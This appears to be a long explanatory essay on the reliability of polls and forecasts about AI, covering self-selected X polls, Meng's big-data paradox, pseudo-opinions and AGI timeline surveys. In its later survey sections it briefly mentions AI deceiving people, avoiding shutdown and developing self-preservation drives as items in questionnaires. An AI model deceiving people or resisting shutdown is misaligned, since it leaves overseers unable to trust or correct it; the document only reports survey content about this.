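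If the chair had asked who expected human-level AI by 2045 and 45 hands had gone up, the count would have been a good record of what the people in the room thought, but a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought. Many of the 79 attendees weren't AI researchers, and all of them had come to a meeting about AI safety.

The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to share one another's statements without permission. Such rules help people speak frankly, but outsiders may learn of a vote only through a number somebody remembers, without the wording of the question or the count of hands. The institute's account of the meeting doesn't mention a vote.

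A show of hands is also public, so a doctoral student who can see how the founders of DeepMind are voting may be tempted to vote with them. The organisers of AI@50 avoided this problem by collecting votes on wireless devices, and slips of paper would work just as well.

The choice of conference can make a large difference to a poll's results. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes on a book by Nick Bostrom, lists several early polls. At AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people working on artificial general intelligence, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. At AI@50 in 2006, about four in five voters chose "more than fifty years" or "never". The two polls asked different questions, so the audiences can't account for the whole difference.

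Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a fairer comparison because they asked people from different conferences the same question. The median answer was 2048 among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2040 among those from the AGI conferences. The groups were small, so some of the eight-year gap may be due to chance.

Müller and Bostrom's survey also shows how to run a conference poll with a known response rate. They sent everyone on their lists a personal link, which made it very hard for uninvited people to vote. They contacted the 111 participants in the AGI conferences about ten days after the event, and 72 (65%) answered. Someone who polls a room by show of hands should at least record how many people were present, so that readers can tell what share of them voted.

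### Two votes on X

On 18 February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked his followers on X which of two models would be "more useful" as the company's next open-source project. One was a fairly small model at the level of o3-mini that would still need specialised chips (GPUs). The other was the best model that could run on a phone. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025) reported that the o3-mini-level model was ahead with about twelve hours of voting left.

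Both answers were votes for an open release, so the poll couldn't measure support for open release, though it was a sensible way to choose between two products. A follower who thought OpenAI should publish nothing, or should publish its most capable model, had to choose something they didn't want or not vote.

An interviewer can record that people refused to choose. For a book published by Packt, the author asked 23 AI experts for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Five declined to give one, even though the author tried hard to persuade them. The same poll on X would not have recorded those five refusals.

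In the second vote, in June 2026, Zixuan Li of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of many of its models, asked X users which kind of licence they preferred. One option was open weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. According to the website Tokenfeed, this option was behind after roughly 1,800 votes, with seven hours left. Someone then posted about the poll on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. The poster included a screenshot of the results and said that nobody was urging anyone to vote a particular way.

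A running total can prompt people to vote without any urging, because it shows each side how many more votes it needs. Suppose a poll had only two options and the MIT licence had 40% of the 1,800 votes, or 720 against 1,080. Another 361 votes from a single forum would put it ahead. The final result may then depend mainly on which side has the larger forum. Organisers can reduce the problem by hiding the totals until voting ends, which most survey forms allow. They can also give each forum or mailing list its own link to see where the votes came from.

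AI Radar's *LLM Market Sentiment* presented the unfinished count as a sign that MIT-licensed weights were "losing ground", and discussed what this could mean for companies choosing a model. But a single poll can't show a decline, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. And the 1,800 people who follow AI on X were not a sample of the companies that buy or install models. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reported that Z.ai published the weights of its new model under the MIT licence on 16 June, within days of the poll.

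### A near-unanimous readership

In December 2025 The Epoch Times, a conservative US newspaper, polled its readers on AI and access to information, and 8,604 responded. Wilson (2025) reports in *Should All Information Be Open to the Public?* that 99% agreed that AI companies should disclose when their systems block, hide or label content. Of the respondents, 96% wanted independent experts to be able to check AI systems for political or demographic bias, and 92% wanted developers to disclose parts of their training data when needed to judge fairness and accuracy.

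For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 99% would be 0.2 points. That margin doesn't apply here, because the respondents selected themselves twice, first by reading the newspaper and then by filling in the form. People who distrust the way technology companies moderate content probably had more reason to do both. The statement was also easy to agree with, since few people would say they support blocking content in secret.

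The same readers were more divided on other questions, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. When asked whether AI platforms should be allowed to limit harmful content even if people disagree about what is harmful, 43% said yes and 40% said no. On whether Congress should set rules for how AI companies moderate content, 63% agreed and 20% disagreed. It is reasonable to conclude that these readers were much keener on disclosure than on regulation. Wilson mostly attributes the results to "readers" or "respondents", and anyone who quotes the 99% should do the same.

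### How far polls on Twitter missed

Nobody can check these polls against the true state of opinion, but similar polls about elections can be compared with the results. Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024), in *Election Polls on Social Media*, studied Twitter polls about the 2020 US presidential election. They estimate that users posted about 130,000 of them, which attracted more than 20 million votes. Donald Trump averaged 58% in 1,440 polls that they judged to measure support for the candidates, but he received 46.8% of the actual vote. Conventional polls underestimated his support, at an average of 42%, but were closer to the result.

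The 58% average mixes preferences with forecasts, because some of the 1,440 polls asked "Who has your vote?" and others asked who would win. A Biden supporter who expected Trump to win would have counted towards Trump in the second kind.

Results also varied far more between individual Twitter polls, which had a standard deviation of about 27 points, than between conventional polls, which had one of about 3. Anyone could easily have found a Twitter poll showing a landslide for either candidate.

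Much of this variation was related to who took part. Twitter doesn't reveal who voted in a poll, so the researchers looked at the accounts that posted, shared or liked it. These users' political leanings, ages, locations and other traits explained about half of the variation in results. With other traits held constant, Trump did 12 points better in polls by Republican-leaning users than in polls by moderates. These are correlations, and a poll that was going well for Trump may have attracted his supporters.

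Fake votes were easy to buy. The researchers posted test polls, paid online shops for 100 votes in each, and added one genuine vote for the other option. In nine trials, the public total was between 120 and 138 because the shops delivered more votes than they had promised. Twitter also showed the researchers a private count, which included only the genuine vote every time. Twitter had apparently recognised the bought votes but still included them in the public total.

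The number of fake votes in the real election polls is harder to estimate. Scarano and colleagues asked 984 poll authors for their private counts, and only 22 replied. In those 22 polls, 57% of the public votes were missing from the private count. But 33 of 82 votes were also missing in a poll that the researchers sent only to colleagues, so the private count evidently leaves out many real people. The 22 poll authors were also self-selected, and any who had bought votes had a good reason not to reply.

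Accounts that looked automated were more common around election polls than around other polls. Polls posted by such accounts did favour Trump, but the share of automated-looking accounts among those who shared or liked a poll had no significant effect on its result once the researchers had allowed for other traits. An organiser who removed every bot would therefore probably still have a badly skewed sample.

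### Why more votes don't help much

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how self-selection affects a result. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between the average among those who answer and the average in the whole population is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that answers. The standard deviation σ measures how divided the population is. On a yes-or-no question where a share *p* would say yes, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 for an even split. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between answering the poll and holding the opinion. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, and positive if supporters are more likely to.

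The derivation of the formula gives everyone in the population two scores. R is 1 if they answer the poll and 0 if not, and G is 1 if they would say yes and 0 if not. The share of yes votes in the poll is the average of R × G, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

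Suppose an account with a million followers posts the question "Should companies publish the weights of their most capable models?" The followers are evenly divided, 10,000 of them vote, and ρ is 0.02.

1. The share who answer is 10,000/1,000,000, so *f* = 0.01.
2. √(0.99/0.01) = 9.95.
3. The error is 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.0995, or about 10 percentage points.

The poll would show 60% in favour when the true figure is 50%. A random sample of 25 people would typically be off by about as much, since its standard error is √(0.25/25) = 0.10, or 10 points. Treating the 10,000 votes as a random sample would give a margin of error of one point.

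Even a correlation of 0.02 matters in this example, because it means that 1.2% of the supporters vote and 0.8% of the opponents do. That could easily happen if one large forum of open-model users shared the link. The organiser couldn't tell from the votes, which contain no information about the people who didn't vote. As Meng points out, ρ can't be estimated from the sample.

Posting the poll again to attract four times as many votes wouldn't help if supporters and opponents responded in the same proportions. If 4.8% of supporters and 3.2% of opponents voted, the result would still be 60%. In the formula, ρ would double to about 0.04, cancelling out the benefit of the larger sample. The supposed margin of error would halve, making the organiser more confident in a result that was still wrong.

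If 80 people vote in an evenly divided room of 100, the same ρ of 0.02 gives an error of 0.02 × √(0.2/0.8) × 0.5 = 0.005, or half a point. In a group this small, ρ will often be larger by chance. If the 20 who don't vote are a random selection, ρ will typically be about 0.1 in either direction, which still gives an error of only 2.5 points.

The table adds two political examples.

| Poll | Votes | Population | ρ | Error |
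|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show of hands | 80 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 points |
| Poll of followers on X | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.02 | 10 points |
| Support for Trump in 2016, using ρ from a large survey | 2.3 million | 230 million | −0.005 | −2.5 points |
| Musk's X poll, August 2024 | 5.85 million | 160 million | 0.09 | 23 points |

The 2016 figure for ρ comes from Meng's analysis of a survey in which Trump supporters were slightly less likely than others to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of all eligible voters would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

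In the August 2024 poll, Elon Musk asked X users to choose between Trump and Kamala Harris, and 73% chose Trump. Jones (2024), in *Meng’s Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll*, compared this with conventional polls that showed an almost even race, and calculated ρ as about 0.9. This is ten times too high because Jones took σ to be 0.05, based on the usual margin of error in polls, when it is 0.5 for an evenly divided electorate. The corrected ρ of 0.09 is still very large, and means that the 5.85 million votes were about as informative as a random sample of five people. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that every vote comes from a different member of the population, and some of Musk's voters were probably foreigners or bots.

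Weighting can reduce the error if the organiser knows enough about the voters, but X doesn't provide the information needed. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the design effect doesn't capture any bias that remains after weighting.

### A test with vaccinations

COVID-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to compare surveys with an official count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with three surveys that had asked US adults whether they had received a first dose.

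| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Ipsos had recruited its panel by randomly selecting postal addresses, and it gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

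These were all formal surveys. The organisers of the Facebook survey invited a random selection of users each day and weighted the answers by age, gender and state, among other things. They didn't weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by almost 20 points. The census survey did weight by education and race, and was still off by 14 points. A vote on X has no random invitations or weights, so it would probably be less representative.

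*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India. A Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and a designed survey of about 2,700 people overestimated it by 14. Evidently, a small designed survey can be far off too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official records and found a median error of 9.8 points.

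The Facebook survey's organisers objected that its critics had judged it by the wrong standard. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of the critics' study, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that the survey overestimated vaccination. But they say they designed it to detect changes and compare places, for which a steady bias does little harm. They calculate that, on a day when the survey was doing badly, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately. That is a good answer to the claim that the survey was worth no more than a random sample of a handful of people. The claim holds for the national vaccination rate but not for every use of the data.

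Their evidence on trends is weaker. In each state, the survey's estimates over time correlated strongly with the official figures, but correlation shows only whether two series rise and fall together. The share of people who have had a first dose can hardly fall, so almost any survey would have correlated strongly. The survey also overstated the increase, because its overestimate grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

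The survey's overestimate could have grown even if people's likelihood of responding had stayed the same. Suppose vaccinated people were always twice as likely as others to respond. With 5% of adults vaccinated, the survey would show 9.5%, and with 50% vaccinated, it would show 67%. It would therefore show a rise of 57 points when the true rise was 45. Similarly, repeated polls on X about open release might correctly show that support is rising but exaggerate how fast.

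### What an informal poll can do

Counting a small group works well if nearly everyone votes. Suppose 80 people in a room of 100 vote, and 48 of them say that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. Depending on what the other 20 think, between 48% and 68% of the room would say yes. A conference could use this result to decide what to discuss in the afternoon, and a professional society could poll its members this way before taking a position. If 10,000 of an account's million followers vote and 60% of them say yes, the same calculation gives a range from 0.6% to 99.6%.

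An organiser with a list of names can also follow up with a few of the people who didn't answer. Müller and Bostrom did this in their poll of highly cited AI authors, pressing 17 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, according to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. Two did, and both gave earlier dates than the group's average. Two replies are too few to show whether the poll was biased, but the check takes little effort, and more replies could have shown the direction of any bias.

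Asking the same people twice can show whether something changed their minds. Suppose the 80 voters answer before and after a debate on open release, using numbered slips so that the organisers can match each person's answers, and 12 switch from no to yes while 3 switch from yes to no. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Two separate shows of hands would reveal only the net change of nine, and a few people arriving late could produce much of that. Two X polls a week apart are worse, because nobody knows how many people voted in both.

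Self-selected respondents are also useful for testing questions, as long as survey software assigns the wordings at random. Posting one version in the morning and another in the evening doesn't count. An organiser with little money could randomly assign the four versions of the open-release question to such respondents before paying for a representative sample. The size of any wording effect may not carry over to the public. Forum members who have argued about open models for years will probably be less affected by a two-sentence argument than people hearing it for the first time.

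Finally, an informal poll can reveal views the organiser hadn't considered. About 2% of the Epoch Times respondents opposed letting independent experts check AI systems for bias. That is roughly 170 people, too many to dismiss as misclicks, and the organiser could ask for their reasons in a follow-up question. Some might distrust the experts, and others might object to the cost or to any outsiders interfering in a private company. The organiser could then list those reasons as answers in a representative survey to measure how common each one is.

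## Checking whether respondents hold the opinion they report

Someone who had never thought about open models before a poll can still choose an answer, and can usually give a reason for it. Researchers call an answer made up on the spot a pseudo-opinion. They can estimate how common pseudo-opinions are by asking about something that doesn't exist.

### Invented laws and invented executives

In the late 1970s the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with those who wanted to repeal the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act". About a third of respondents gave an opinion. Other respondents first got a filter question, which asked whether they had an opinion on the matter, and no more than about one in ten of them gave one. The Washington Post asked a national sample the question without a filter in 1995, and 43% took a side.

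These people's answers may still reflect a real attitude, though not one about the act. Someone who distrusts the government, for example, might want to repeal any act with a name like that. Similarly, respondents who oppose "open-source release of frontier models" may be expressing their opposition to technology companies rather than a view about release.

Landymore (2026), in *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI*, reports a survey in which more than half of men claimed to know about an AI figure who doesn't exist. Filter questions, which screen out respondents who have no opinion, work only if people admit what they don't know. Men who claim to know about an invented person may also report opinions about frontier models that they don't hold.

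Including wrong answers among the options can reveal some guessing. In *My hobby*, Leo Gao (2026), who blogs as nablatheta, describes questions he paid a polling company to ask Americans. When asked what Sam Altman was known for, 36% correctly chose entrepreneur, 59% hadn't heard of him or didn't know, and 5% chose musician, actor or congressperson. If guessers chose evenly among the four occupations, fewer than 2% of respondents guessed correctly. Guessing was much more common on another question, where 42% chose "X Combinator", apparently a made-up variant of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and only 32% chose the right answer.

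### Two years to AGI

In the 2023 AIMS survey, which did not define its terms, US adults' median forecasts were two years to AGI, five to human-level AI and five to superintelligence. These forecasts would be coherent if, as the Sentience Institute suggested, the public expects AI to become general in its abilities first and to reach human and then superhuman levels shortly afterwards.

But people who had never heard the terms could have produced the same medians by going on the words alone. "General" sounds easier to achieve than "human-level" or "super", and might describe the chatbots that had just become popular. The medians also don't show that any individual put the milestones in that order, since each median comes from a separate set of answers.

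The survey also found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. The two figures add up to 108%, so some people's position seems to have depended on whether the question asked about support or opposition.

People can tell the milestones apart when a pollster describes them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI", and expected the second to take much longer. They had read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents agreed, so they weren't simply repeating the description.

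Even when polls describe superhuman AI to respondents, the answers vary widely. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% expected it to be developed. In Gao's polling, only 25% thought in mid-2025 that it would ever be possible, and 35% thought so about half a year later. Different samples and answer options could explain part of the gap, but a difference of more than thirty points between competent polls suggests that most people had not made up their minds.

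In its April 2023 report, Rethink Priorities called the subject of its poll complicated and probably new to most respondents. It said more work was needed to make sure that its questions measured meaningful attitudes "rather than pseudo-opinions", and it was running a qualitative study of how people think about these questions to help with this. Only 4% of its sample answered "don't know" about a pause on AI research, and only 2% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm, but a low "don't know" figure doesn't prove that people have thought about a question. In the same poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

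### Experts who don't know the terms

Even AI researchers may not know the terms a poll uses. In late 2024 Gao told some friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, wouldn't know what AGI was. To test this, he stopped people in the hall there and asked whether they knew what the letters stood for. If they said yes, he asked them to say it. Of the 38 people he counted, 24 (63%) answered correctly.

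Most of the other 14 simply said no. A few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one tried "Amazon general intelligence".

When Gao posted the result online, several people refused to believe it. One suggested that those who said no might have been obstinate sceptics who regard AGI as a buzzword with no fixed meaning. Gao replied that he had been careful to ask what the letters stood for, not what AGI meant, and that the people who said no seemed confused rather than dismissive. Another reader asked whether some respondents knew the idea but not its English name. Gao hadn't recorded where people came from, but thought it very unlikely that this was true of many, because nearly all the research literature is in English. A third reader admitted that they would probably have said no just to hear what the questioner would say next.

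Gao left out two people who said yes but walked away before giving an answer. Including them would put the result between 60% and 65%, so they hardly matter. The obstinate sceptics would matter only if there were many of them. One doubter said that anything below 95% would have been surprising, but for the result to reach 95%, 12 of the 14 would have had to know the term and hide it.

The small sample is a bigger weakness. Even if the 38 people were a random selection of attendees, which people walking around a conference hall are not, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 77%. Gao repeated the poll with 115 people at NeurIPS in 2025 and published the result as a chart.

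A researcher who has never heard of AGI may still have thought hard about when machines will outperform people. AI Impacts gave its participants a definition of HLMI and didn't rely on their knowing the term, so Gao's result gives little reason to doubt its forecasts. The result would be a serious problem for a poll that asked the same researchers "When will AGI arrive?" without defining AGI.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about more specialised vocabulary. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

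| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (making AI pursue human values) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (AIs with different goals tending to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
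| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

The paper's abstract says only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and at least 37% knew a little about it. Quoting the abstract therefore exaggerates the experts' ignorance. The last two rows give context for the others, since around two in five experts were just as unfamiliar with standard machine learning terms.

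Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about 25 people, so 15% is about four of them. The strongest correlation, between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing with the same statement, was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers.

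Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. Worried people may also be more likely to read about safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through an AI safety fellowship, and they would score high on both worry and knowledge of the research. He tried to test the effect of information by randomly giving participants one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Views barely changed, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

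Two other results are relevant to whether these experts had settled opinions. Just over half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them hardly knew the term. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could believe both, but some of those people may just have tended to agree with the statements they were given.

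### Testing what respondents know

Pollsters can separate informed answers from uninformed ones by testing what respondents know about AI. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether AI could already do each of 16 things, such as translate correctly, deceive people or run a successful company. Respondents with 12 or more correct answers went into a high-knowledge group, those with 8 to 11 into a moderate group and the rest into a low group.

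| View of superhuman AI | High (24% of sample) | Moderate (61%) | Low (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be developed | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 24% | 31% |
| Not sure whether it will be developed | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to develop it | 55% | 60% | 55% |

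The low group was about twice as likely as the high group to be unsure, but 85% of it still made a prediction.

Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI are more ready to recognise its risks and support stronger regulation. This finding is convenient for the survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments. In October 2025, the month the survey finished, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

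The finding partly reflects how knowledge was scored. Respondents were marked correct for saying that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe AI can already do those things will see more danger in it, whatever else they know. The institute could check how much this matters by leaving those items out and sorting respondents again. The "moderate" label may also be generous. If respondents only had to say whether AI can do each thing now, someone answering by coin toss would get eight right on average, which is enough for the moderate group.

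Testing people is still better than asking them how much they know. Among those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 36% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 15% of high scorers. Among the same self-described experts, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Some of them may have real expertise and disagree with the test's answer key. Others may be claiming knowledge they don't have, like the men who said they had heard of the imaginary executive.

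For the open-release question, one factual item might be enough: "If a company publishes a model's files and later finds that the model is dangerous, can it take back every copy?" The introduction to the open-release question gives the answer, so the item checks whether respondents read and understood it. Organisers can report results separately for those who get it right and those who get it wrong, but they shouldn't exclude the second group, because citizens may have a legitimate preference without knowing the details.

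### Asking again, and asking why

A "not sure" option is the easiest check, and a filter question is a stronger version of it. Both can also screen out people who have a real preference but little confidence in it, so a poll with a filter should report how many people the filter removed.

Asking for reasons shows whether people understood the question, but it may not show what produced their answers. Gao asked Americans whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health. Those with doubts mostly mentioned overpopulation and inequality. He then ran a version that told people to assume those problems were solved, and the answers hardly changed. Gao guesses that the real objection was a general feeling about the idea. A commenter on *My hobby* at the forum LessWrong offered another explanation, that the question was about the respondent's own choice, and one person living forever wouldn't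 overcrowd the planet.

Asking the same people the same question twice can reveal guessing that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose a poll asks 1,000 people whether companies should be allowed to publish a model's files, and they split 500 to 500. A month later the totals are the same, but 200 people have changed sides. If those 200 were answering at random, about 200 others who also answered at random will have given the same answer twice by chance, so roughly 400 of the 1,000 had no settled view. The political scientist Philip Converse found a pattern like this among Americans interviewed between 1956 and 1960. On the government's role in housing and electricity, answers changed much as they would if a minority had firm views and everyone else answered at random. This method gives only a rough estimate, because some people change their minds for good reasons and others remember what they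 said last time.

In a single interview, pollsters can check whether a respondent's forecasts are consistent. The chance that superintelligence exists by 2036 can't be lower than the chance that it exists by 2031, so a respondent who gives 40% for 2031 and 30% for 2036 has made a mistake. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents thought human extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought it was within 50. These totals are consistent, but individuals could still have contradicted themselves, so a pollster should count how many did. The check is also easy to pass when the two questions appear together. Someone who answers "50%" for every date passes too, and may only mean that they have no idea.

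A harder test is to ask different people related questions. Gao found that 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, while 12% favoured building AI that repeatedly improves itself. Each question went to between 200 and 500 people, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers expect self-improvement to be one of the main routes to superintelligence. A reader on LessWrong suggested that the extra 6% answered based on how the words felt, though some people may expect the improvement to stop at a safe level.

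The most expensive check is to give people time and information. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions experts from different sides, and then answers the same survey again. If support for open release rose from 30% to 50% over a weekend, 30% would still better describe the public, since most people had not taken part, but 50% would be a better guide to what voters might think after a long public debate, provided the briefings were fair.

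## Comparing timeline forecasts and scoring them against events

Briefings and discussion may improve a forecast, but only events can show whether it was right, and superintelligence hasn't arrived. Until it does, readers can compare the dates that different groups give and check how well similar forecasters have answered questions that events have already settled.

| Who answered | When | Event | Even chance by |
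|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | HLMI, loosely defined | 2040 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
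| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| US adults | 2018 | HLMI, loosely defined | 54% chance by 2028 |

The last row comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford University. Its definition required machines to beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks.

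The LEAP dates apply only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Someone who shared all the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert would give an 80% chance that this happens and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Their overall chance for 2050 would be 0.8 × 50% = 40%. It would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, so their date without the condition would be about 2057. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore be about seven years too early.

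AI Impacts has since published its December 2024 survey, so the 2047 forecast is no longer from its latest survey and should be quoted with the year of the survey it came from. The Forecasting Research Institute has also published two more LEAP waves, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. They cover the dangers and benefits of AI, and neither gives a new date for AGI.

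### Definition, date and group

The largest difference in the table comes from the definition. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in October 2023 put HLMI 69 years before FAOL, and AI Impacts randomly assigned which of the two each person forecast. A change of definition doesn't always matter so much. The safety leaders' milestone includes manual jobs, and one leader said that leaving those out would bring the date forward by only one to three years.

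AI Impacts' series is the best evidence on how much the date of a survey matters, because its HLMI question hardly changed. The forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023. According to AI Impacts, the expected time to human-level performance fell by between one and five decades over those fourteen months, depending on the question. ChatGPT's release during that period is the obvious explanation, but the surveys can't confirm it because they mostly questioned different people. Grace and colleagues had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, so at least 2,040 of the 2023 participants were new.

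Forecasts move too unevenly for anyone to update an old one by extrapolation. The 2047 date for HLMI would hardly have changed by December 2026 at the pace of the six quiet years, but at the pace of the fastest fourteen months it would have moved 35 years earlier, to 2012, which has already passed.

LEAP can track individuals' answers over time, and most have changed very little. On its question about the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, 74% of those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-point scale. Another 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down, so these changes partly offset each other and the average rose only slightly. LEAP does not yet have this comparison for the AGI date.

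The type of expert seems to matter less than one might expect. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same AGI question in the same weeks and gave dates three years apart. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%. This agreement is notable because some of those people build AI and others have no professional reason to follow it, but groups that all expect "substantial advances" could still disagree by decades about AGI.

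Polls disagree on whether the public expects advanced AI sooner or later than experts do. In 2018 the median American gave a better than even chance of HLMI by 2028, while researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023, using a stricter definition, gave it a 10% chance by 2027. In spring 2026, however, LEAP's public participants expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2037, seven years later than the experts did. The two public polls differ in their questions, recruitment and timing, so it would be rash to conclude that the public has become more sceptical.

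It is also impossible to divide the 17-year gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts among its causes. The surveys were about two months apart, so timing can't explain much. The safety leaders had to allow for robots, which should have made their date later. LEAP's panelists had to allow for every office occupation, for the system being on sale, and for a majority of colleagues admitting that it met the definition, which should have made their date later too. The safety leaders were selected by their beliefs, and this probably explains a good part of the gap, but the only way to find out how much would be to ask them LEAP's question.

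### The mathematics forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous mathematics problems, called the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 LEAP asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median expert forecast of 60% for 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

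A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median expert's 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which is respectable. But the experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them put the chance at around 81%, which scores 0.04, and another quarter put it at only 30%, which scores 0.49.

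The 2040 score ignores when the problem was solved. If a problem were equally likely to be solved in any year it remained open, a 60% chance over fifteen years would mean about 6% a year, since 0.94^15 is about 0.4. The solution came roughly a year after the survey, so on that assumption the median expert had given it about a 6% chance of coming so soon. Anyone who expected AI to improve over time would have given the first year an even lower chance. One such surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because things with a 6% chance sometimes happen.

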